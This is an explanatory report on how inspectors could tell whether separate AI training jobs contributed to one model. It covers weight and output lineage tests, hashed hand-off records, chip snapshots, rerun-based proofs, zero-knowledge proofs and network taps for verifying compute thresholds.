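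The robust test can also compare models of different sizes, layer by layer. Meta made two smaller Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its units and layers. The test identified which of the original layers went into each smaller model. It may therefore still link two jobs when a developer shrinks the model between them.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compare models by how the overall size of their weights varies from layer to layer. Across more than 110 pairs of models, the resulting similarity score distinguished between independent models, models of different sizes from one series, and models with a common base. A moderately high score may reflect a common developer rather than shared weights, because models from one series have similar designs and training methods.

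Pairs with a common base all scored close to 1, so Chen and colleagues added a second score based on how far the main directions in the weights have rotated. This score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more of one data set, and was only 0.208 for Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-tuned version. The score can suggest which of several checkpoints is closest to a given model, but it also depends on the training method, so it can't reliably show how much training separates two models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar fingerprint stays stable after instruction tuning, quantisation and pruning.

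### When only the outputs are available

A developer may let outsiders use a model but keep its weights secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester gives the same short prompts to a model and its suspected parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The tester then compares the model in the same way with a set of control models that are not its parents. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the model agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with that control. The test reports a link only if it can reject all of these hypotheses.

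On two collections totalling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts for each model, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. Increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 on the larger collection raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported links that were real from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also flags models that are similar for reasons other than a real link.

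Shared training data is one such reason. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models' late layers favour in response to 250 factual prompts. Independently trained models with identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from a common base had 0.39. After a correction for vocabulary, the figures were 0.35 and 0.33. This kind of evidence could therefore wrongly suggest that separate models share an origin when a laboratory has only trained them on the same data. Different outputs do not rule out common data. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models could be told apart by their text even when they had trained on exactly the same data.

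*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find all of a model's ancestors when it has several. The method repeatedly sets aside the candidate most similar to the model until none of the rest is unusually similar. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 candidates on average. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and those in the study by Nikolić and colleagues had at most 4 billion. The example model is at least 50 times as large.

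Output tests are therefore best for choosing which weights to request. An inspector who already has the weights has little reason to rely on output tests.

### Looking for traces of one job's data

A model tends to memorise text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. They take a sample of the run's training texts and measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. They then use a second, unrelated model to correct for texts that are easy for any model to predict. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these corrected probabilities and the order in which the run used the texts.

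The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the run. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an independent model should not favour the later texts, whatever data it trained on. The correlation in related models is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is clear in a large sample. In tests of more than 40 models fine-tuned from bases with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about 10^−8 for all but six. The test still gave a p-value below 10^−10 after 544 billion tokens of further training on one model, and below 10^−4 after 2,300 billion tokens on another.

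It also revealed an apparent error in the published documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a research model that seems to have been trained on a different version of its data set from the one listed.

This test could help with attribution in a way that weight comparisons cannot, because an inspector can apply it to one job's data at a time. If job 2 continued from job 1's checkpoint, job 2's final weights should contain traces of job 1's data order, but job 1's final weights cannot contain traces of job 2's order, because job 2 shuffled its data later. If two models branched from a common trunk, both should contain traces of the trunk's data order, but neither should contain traces of the order used in the other's branch. This is an inference from how the test works, not a published result, and it would need trials on much larger models.

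The test requires the developer's record of the order of the training texts, and either the suspect model's probabilities or many of its answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal everything could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. If a laboratory reused one shuffled order for several separate models, the test would falsely link them.

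Other researchers try to work out which model descends from which without that record. MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone. It connects models whose weights are close and uses the shape of the weights' distribution to decide which is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that models assign to texts. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes that task's texts more probable, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. On 25 small family trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing on most of them. It assumes that the inspector has every model in the tree and knows all the fine-tuning tasks. Both methods give each model only one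 parent, so neither can represent a merge.

### Successive checkpoints and replicas

The example run's three sequential jobs are the easiest case. Each job's final weights should match the others' in a weight test, and the rotation measure might suggest their order. If the developer kept the file that the second job loaded, an inspector doesn't need statistics, because that file should be identical to the one the first job saved.

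Replicas that train in parallel will also match, but so would three separate models that started from the same checkpoint and never exchanged anything. The size of the difference between their weights is more informative. With plain DiLoCo and an exchange every 500 steps, all the sites return to the same weights at each exchange, so copies saved at the same moment can differ by at most 500 steps of separate training, or 0.04% of the run's 1.25 million steps. Models that separated months earlier would have had far longer to diverge.

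Nearly identical checkpoints from late in the two jobs would be strong evidence that the sites had recently shared weights. But one site might have stored a backup of the other's checkpoint, so the inspector also has to establish that the job at each site produced the file found there.

### Why merging usually needs a common start

Merging two models by averaging their weights works only if the weights between them also make a good model. Each point on a straight line from one set of weights to the other is a weighted average of the two, and so a possible merge. If the prediction error stays low along the whole line, the models are linearly connected, a property researchers call linear mode connectivity. The error can instead rise sharply in the middle, in which case an average of the two will be poor even though both originals are good.

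In the tiny two-unit network, for example, the original and its swapped version both return whatever number they receive. Averaging their weights combines 1 with −1 at every position, so every weight becomes zero and the merged network returns zero for every input. Large models with different random starts have the same problem across thousands of units in every layer. A developer can try to line up the units before merging, but this does not help where the two models have learned different things.

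Models that continue from the same checkpoint usually keep corresponding units in the same positions, so averaging their weights is much more likely to work, though it can still fail if they train separately for too long. A developer that plans to merge three jobs therefore has good reason to start them from a common checkpoint. Their weights will then match in a lineage test even before the merge, but the match does not show that the developer intends to merge them.

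After the merge, an inspector who has all four files can check the arithmetic directly:

θ(merged) = λ1 × θ1 + λ2 × θ2 + λ3 × θ3

Here each θ is a set of weights and each λ is the share given to it. In the example, this equation has to hold for 200 billion weights with the same three shares, apart from rounding, so unrelated files could not satisfy it by chance. If the developer used different shares for different layers, the inspector can solve for each layer's shares separately. Further training after the merge would make the equation only approximate, and the inspector would have to use statistical tests instead.

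Separately trained parts may not need to start from the same weights if the developer combines them as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because the parts are not averaged. Comparing the jobs' weights with each other could then show no link. But each expert in the finished model should still resemble the weights from the job that trained it, and a layer-by-layer test might detect this. Zhu and colleagues found a similar partial link in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which took some of its layers from Mistral 7B.

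### Related weights can belong to different models

A match shows shared lineage, but that is not enough to show that two jobs belong to one model. The 69 related pairs in the study by Zhu and colleagues include many separate products. Llemma descends from CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2. Orca 2 also descends from Llama 2, but not through CodeLlama. The test gives the same result for Llemma and CodeLlama, where one model's training continues the other's, as for Llemma and Orca 2, which only share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish direct descent from a common ancestor.

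A match may not mean that the models shared any training. The null hypothesis concerns only the random starting weights, which a program generates from a number called a seed. If a laboratory uses the same seed and architecture for two runs, both begin with identical weights, and the test would probably show a link even though neither run used the other's computation. An inspector should therefore ask for the seeds, or compare the starting weights if the laboratory kept them.

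| Pair of jobs | Do they contribute to one model? | Would their weights match? |
|---|---|---|
| Successive jobs of one run | yes | yes |
| Replicas that exchange updates | yes | yes |
| Jobs from a common checkpoint, merged later | yes | yes |
| Separately started jobs, combined as experts | yes | probably not with each other |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one base, released separately | no | yes |
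| Two separate runs with the same seed | no | probably |
| Training of a teacher, then of its student | no | normally not |

How much a match proves depends on the rule. Under the European Commission's broad reading of a model's life cycle, two branches by the same developer might count together, so a match would be strong evidence for counting the jobs together. If a rule counts only the compute behind one set of weights, the inspector still has to show which jobs contributed to those weights.

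Two models can also be related even if their weights don't match. Distillation passes a teacher model's abilities to a student but not its weights, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count the two as independent. Wu and colleagues tested five models that had been distilled from DeepSeek's R1 but began as other models. For all five, their method ranked the documented base model among the two most likely candidates. An inspector who traced weights in such a case would find the base model but not the teacher, and would miss the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

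All the tests that compare weights require the weight files. Developers of leading models often keep their weights secret, and they may delete old checkpoints simply to free storage, since each takes up 2.8 terabytes. If only the final weights of the example run survive, an inspector has nothing from the earlier jobs to compare them with. A developer could also hand over a file from another job, so the inspector needs records, or a commitment lodged during training, to show which job produced the file.

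## Linking jobs through training records that an inspector can check

A developer can lodge a commitment to a checkpoint with a regulator as soon as a job saves it. The commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole file, and it does not reveal the model. With SHA-256, a standard method, the hash is 32 bytes long, even for the example run's 2.8-terabyte checkpoint. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

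If the developer submits hashes of the first and last checkpoint of every job, an inspector can link two jobs by matching the last hash of one to the first hash of the other. A match is the most direct evidence that one job continued another. The method works regardless of who rented the chips, how long the gap between jobs was, or whether the checkpoint was moved over a network or on a disk.

### The hand-off record

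The record for the example run's three sequential jobs could look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

| Job | Hash of first checkpoint | Hash of last checkpoint | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3f9a | b27c | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | b27c | 51de | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 51de | e804 | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Job 2 starts from the file that job 1 ended with, and job 3 starts from the file that job 2 ended with. All three jobs therefore contributed to the weights with hash e804, and their compute totals 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If another job also started from the file with hash b27c, it would be a branch, and its compute would not have gone into the e804 weights.

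The sites have to agree on exactly what they hash. A cluster may split a checkpoint into a different number of files or convert its numbers to another format, which changes the hash but not the weights. If the next job also uses the optimiser's state, the hash should cover that too.

Developers can hash a large file in blocks with a Merkle tree. A program hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The example checkpoint has 2.8 million one-megabyte blocks. An inspector who knows the root can check any block using about 22 other hashes, without the rest of the file.

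Matching hashes are enough to link two jobs if the developer is honest. They do not show that job 2 loaded the file, that job 1's training produced it, or that either job used the declared compute. A dishonest developer could also declare no connection between the jobs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a developer that reports one long run as many shorter ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the previous run ended.

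Shavit's remedy is to require every new run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number program. An inspector can then run the program and check that it produces the same weights. A 256-bit seed allows 2^256 different starts, but even the part of a model on one chip has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so trained weights will practically never match the output of any seed. Job 2's developer would have to declare the checkpoint the job started from, because a declared seed would fail the check.

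### Records for parallel and merged training

Parallel jobs need a record of every exchange. If the example run used DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps, each of its three sites would submit a hash of its update at each exchange, and the developer would submit a hash of the new shared weights. These four hashes per exchange would total 1.6 megabytes over all 12,500 exchanges. Storing the updates themselves would take about 15 petabytes without compression.

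With a complete record of the exchanges, an inspector can use the formula for the outer update to check each one and to tell whether a site is missing. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.50 received updates of 0.03, 0.06 and 0 from the three sites, and the new shared value was 0.46. If the developer left the site with the update of 0.06 out of the record, the remaining two updates would average 0.015, and the formula would give 0.48 instead of 0.46. No single change to the settings would hide this mismatch across 200 billion weights.

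The inspector also needs a site's training data, in the order it was used, and the state of its AdamW optimiser, which sites do not send each other, to check what that site did between exchanges. Repeating 100 steps at one site takes about 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or four to five hours on 100 H100s. In asynchronous training, the record must also show which replicas contributed to each update, how their contributions were weighted and when they arrived.

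When a developer merges models by averaging their weights, it records the hash of each input file, that file's share of the average, and the hash of the result. An inspector with the files can then repeat the averaging. Each input also needs its own hand-off records going back to randomly initialised weights, which show whether the inputs share any earlier training. If the developer instead combines the inputs as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the record has to state which weights came from which file. Any training after the merge is another job that starts from the merged file.

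### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit proposes having the chips produce part of the record. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work, copy the part of the model in its memory and hash the copy. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them in advance could swap in other weights just before the copy was made.

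The developer keeps the copied weights and a training transcript, made up of the data in order, the settings, the random seed and checkpoints from throughout the job. An inspector later visits a random sample of chips, reads their hashes and asks the developer for the transcript of the training that produced the weights behind each hash. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first provide only hashes of the transcript. The full version would go into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

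A few snapshots can be enough to link the jobs. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a single chip that worked on job 3 of the example run for 33 days would have a 96% chance of holding at least one snapshot from that job. An inspector should then be able to use the transcript for that snapshot to trace the training back through jobs 2 and 1.

Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector must sample to have a 90% chance of catching a run of a given size. For a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, an owner of 100,000 chips would face about 770 inspections a year. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from before a run reaches the limit does not show a violation. The example run uses 2.4 times the European threshold, so the guarantee only just covers it. If several owners each contribute a few chips to a run, inspectors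 would have to treat all the owners' chips as one pool and take many more samples.

Nobody has built this system, so its overhead has not been measured. The chip's software would need to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit leaves both problems open and would exempt some chips until researchers solve the second. A government with unlimited physical access to its chips could also tamper with them, so inspectors would have to check for damage as well as read hashes.

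### Rerunning parts of a job

A transcript is useful only if an inspector can tell a true one from a false one. Repeating the whole run would settle this but would cost as much as the original training. Proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, repeats only parts of it. The developer saves the weights every k steps. The inspector checks that the first weights look random, chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and trains from the earlier one on the recorded data. The segment passes if:

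‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W(i+k) is the developer's later checkpoint, W′(i+k) is the inspector's result, and the bars denote the distance between them. The tolerance ε is needed because repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

The tolerance is also a weakness because it can let false records pass. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, cites several papers in which researchers produced false records that could pass the test. Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle who owns a model, so they worried mainly about outsiders who had the final weights but not the true record. A developer hiding a training run has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false one than on the original training.

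Shavit defines a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-transcript. An inspector's test should almost always accept true transcripts, run quickly, and make it impractical to produce a substantially different transcript that passes. No known method meets this goal. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot know which weights a chip will later record. Committing to data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret.

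Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, resists several known attacks. It relies on models temporarily fitting recent training data too closely, so a checkpoint shows which data the developer has just used. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always do this and that the method covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer.

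The number of reruns an inspector needs depends on how much of the record is false. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, gives the chance of finding at least one fault:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of false entries and n the number checked at random. If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks find at least one with 95% probability, however long the record is.

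Short segments therefore take much less compute to check. If the example developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the run has 1,250 segments and the checkpoints fill 3.5 petabytes. Rerunning 300 segments would take 24% of the original compute. Rerunning 300 single steps would take only 0.024%, but the inspector would need the exact weights before each one, and saving the weights at every step would fill 3.5 exabytes, a thousand times as much. The developer could instead recreate the missing weights from the nearest earlier checkpoint, but that would mean repeating about 500 steps for each check, or 12% of the run for all 300.

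Random checks are better at catching widespread cheating than a hidden hand-off between jobs. A developer might need to falsify only one segment to pretend that job 2 began from a random start, and ten random checks across the whole run would find that segment less than 1% of the time. An inspector should always rerun the beginning of each job. It would also help to measure the prediction error of every saved checkpoint, which takes little compute, and to rerun any segment in which the error falls unusually fast.

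### Why different chips give different results

Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

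Different types of chip divide a large calculation among their processors differently and wait different times for data from memory, so they add numbers in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip with the same data, software and random seed. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. The final weights also differed, so their hashes would not match even if everyone had been honest.

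The researchers solve this by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Rounding removes most of the small differences between chips. Some remain because a number can fall almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values, so that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

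With this log, all three types of chip produced identical weights for the 23-million-parameter image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, as in proof-of-learning.

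Exact results make disputes easy to settle. The developer and the auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they move down the tree one level at a time, following the earliest branch that differs, until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For 1,250 checkpoints this takes about 11 comparisons.

The method would be hard to use on the example run. GPT-2's log takes roughly 35 kilobytes per token, which would be about 700 petabytes for 20 trillion tokens, and a larger model has many more intermediate results to record. Large runs also normally use 16-bit numbers, which chips process much faster than 64-bit ones. Srivastava and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work.

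An inspector could instead make reruns exact by fixing the order of operations on one type of chip. When researchers in France did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, training slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. Cankaya argues that the rerun does not need identical chips if the developer records the chip type, software, batch size and division of work, because a program can then imitate the original order of additions. He has demonstrated this for running a 4-billion-parameter model, but not for training one.

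Even exact replay will sometimes fail to match an honest record, because chips occasionally make undetected errors. The French researchers cite a rate of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 170 to 1,700 errors in the example run. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of cheating.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that job 2 turned the weights with hash b27c into those with hash 51de without revealing either set of weights.

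Such proofs take far more computation than the training they check. Srivastava and colleagues report that an earlier system needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with about 10 million parameters. Their own method trained and audited the same step in six seconds, but it requires an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights. The largest training proof so far takes about 250 seconds and covers one step of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model, using a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. These systems also convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

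In June 2026, the French researchers proposed a way to make such proofs practical for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, would avoid proving every operation and instead combine hashes, random checks and proofs:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the model's design, its data and its starting weights.
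2. The inspector picks random items from the data. The developer performs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that the step follows the declared design. This is the "genesis proof".
3. During training, the developer hashes selected intermediate results at every step and links them in a chain.
4. The inspector chooses steps at random. The developer reruns each one and proves that a random sample of its numbers agrees with the published hashes.

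If 1% of the entries in any large table of results were wrong, an inspector who checked 4,605 random entries would have only a 10^−20 chance of missing the error. Each step's weights follow from the previous step's weights and updates, so the steps should form a chain from a run's first weights to its last.

The proof can also carry a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t)

F(t) is the total after step t, and F_step(t) is the compute that step used. The developer declares a maximum in advance, and no valid proof exists for a step that exceeds it. In the example run, the total would be 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP after job 1, and job 2 would have to continue from that figure rather than zero.

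The genesis proof does not enforce this by itself. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe it, the proof shows that training began from the declared weights, but not that those weights were untrained. A developer could therefore present job 1's final checkpoint as the start of a new run. Shavit's rule about seeds would prevent this.

The design would also make some false claims about compute easy to detect. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, the chance of finding undeclared data in Q random checks is 1 − α^(−Q). If the developer used twice the declared amount, seven checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

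Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system, which has not been built, would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make the calculations exactly repeatable. They estimate that proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, but most checks would cover only a small part of a step. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The first version would cover only dense pre-training at one site, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

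### Network taps and sealed sites

Hashes from the developer's own software are only as reliable as that software. Some designs therefore add a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features in chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

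Cankaya's design combines taps with reruns. Inspectors seal a group of machines so that data can enter and leave only through tapped cables. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes outside, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a sealed room at the same site, where computers repeat the work. The developer, the inspector and a third party each provide one of these computers, and the room releases a result only if the computers agree, so no side has to trust another's chips.

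The sealed group can be as small as a few hundred chips when it only runs finished models. Training is harder because so many chips exchange updates. Cankaya would either seal the whole training cluster or tap its internal cables, though the traffic there may be too heavy to record more than random samples.

Training at several sites makes inspection harder still. A sealed site is easiest to check when little data leaves it, but each site in the example run would send 6.7 petabytes of updates if it exchanged them every 100 steps. A developer could hide other data in that much traffic. The inspector at one site also cannot tell what happens to an update after it leaves.

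Updates are predictable, and Cankaya wants an inspector to be able to recompute almost all outgoing traffic from the recorded work. If a rerun gives exactly the update that left the site, the transfer had no room for hidden data. Taps at both ends would also give good evidence for attribution, since matching hashes would show that the update left one site and arrived at the other. Compression and encryption would have to be repeatable too, or the hashes would not match.

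This answer works less well when different organisations control parts of the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that an inspector can observe every link between machines, and they list training at several sites as an unsolved problem. The hashes from all the sites would have to agree despite different clocks and delays, even if one site reported false hashes. The team expects to solve this by extending its design, but has not yet shown how.

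Jobs that run in sequence are easier to link because only one checkpoint has to pass between sites at each hand-off, and both sites can hash it. If someone carries it on a disk, inspectors would have to record the disk as it leaves and arrives.

### Jobs missing from the record

A valid record shows that the declared jobs took place as described, but not that the developer declared every job. Baker and colleagues, like Erben and colleagues, therefore treat the search for undeclared work as a separate task.

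Hand-off records reveal some omissions by themselves:

| What the developer leaves out | Would the rest of the record reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Job 1 | yes, because job 2's starting weights match no seed or declared checkpoint |
| Job 2 | yes, because job 3's starting weights match nothing in the record |
| Job 3 | only if the inspector can hash the weights actually in use |
| One of three parallel sites | yes, because the recorded updates do not produce the shared weights |
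| One input to a merge | yes, because the average does not match the result |
| A separate branch | no |
| A job that only generated training data | probably not, because it changed no weights |

An inspector should therefore start with the weights that users receive and trace the record backwards. This identifies every job that directly changed those weights. The European total also includes compute used to generate private training data, and that compute needs a separate record. If the developer keeps a model secret, the inspector may have no final weights to start from.

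To find undeclared jobs, an inspector has to account for the total working time of the owner's registered chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the total with physical sensors. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's unused memory with random data and asking for parts of it at unpredictable moments, which would leave little memory for a hidden job.

Small errors in this accounting matter more for large owners. If an owner runs 7,000 H100s for a year at 40% of peak speed, a 5% error could hide 0.44 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of one example job. With 100,000 H100s, the same error could hide 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than two and a half complete example runs. Accounting also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, staff interviews and whistleblowers.

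### What exists and what is only a proposal

Developers already have most of what they need for a basic hand-off record. They save checkpoints and training logs, and hashing a file is routine. A regulator would need to set a common format, require developers to submit the hashes on time, and store the hashes safely. Methods that can catch a dishonest developer are much less advanced.

| Method | What the developer keeps | What the inspector checks | Extra cost | Largest test |
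|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots (Shavit) | copied weights and transcripts | whether a transcript explains a snapshot | not measured | none |
| Proof-of-learning | regular checkpoints and data order | reruns of chosen segments | 2.78 GB per step for GPT-2 if every step is saved | small models only |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | rounding choices and hashes | an exact rerun | 20% to 40% more training time | 117 million parameters |
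| Existing zero-knowledge proofs | private inputs to the proof | a proof of one step | about 250 seconds per fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters |
| Proposed zero-knowledge system (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | chained hashes and recent weights | proofs of random steps | estimated at 2% to 10% | none for the whole system |
| Taps and reruns (Cankaya) | recorded traffic | reruns of random samples | goal of under 10% of hardware cost | replay of a 4-billion-parameter model in use, not in training |

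Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic as his design requires. He hopes inspectors could install a system within weeks or months of an agreement, using parts already on sale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version of their system to take about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips. Baker and colleagues consider staff-based methods the closest to ready, and expect developers could evade technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

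Shavit suggests that companies start by publishing hashes of the transcripts of their large runs and helping one another check them. This would test the methods on real training before any law or treaty depended on them.
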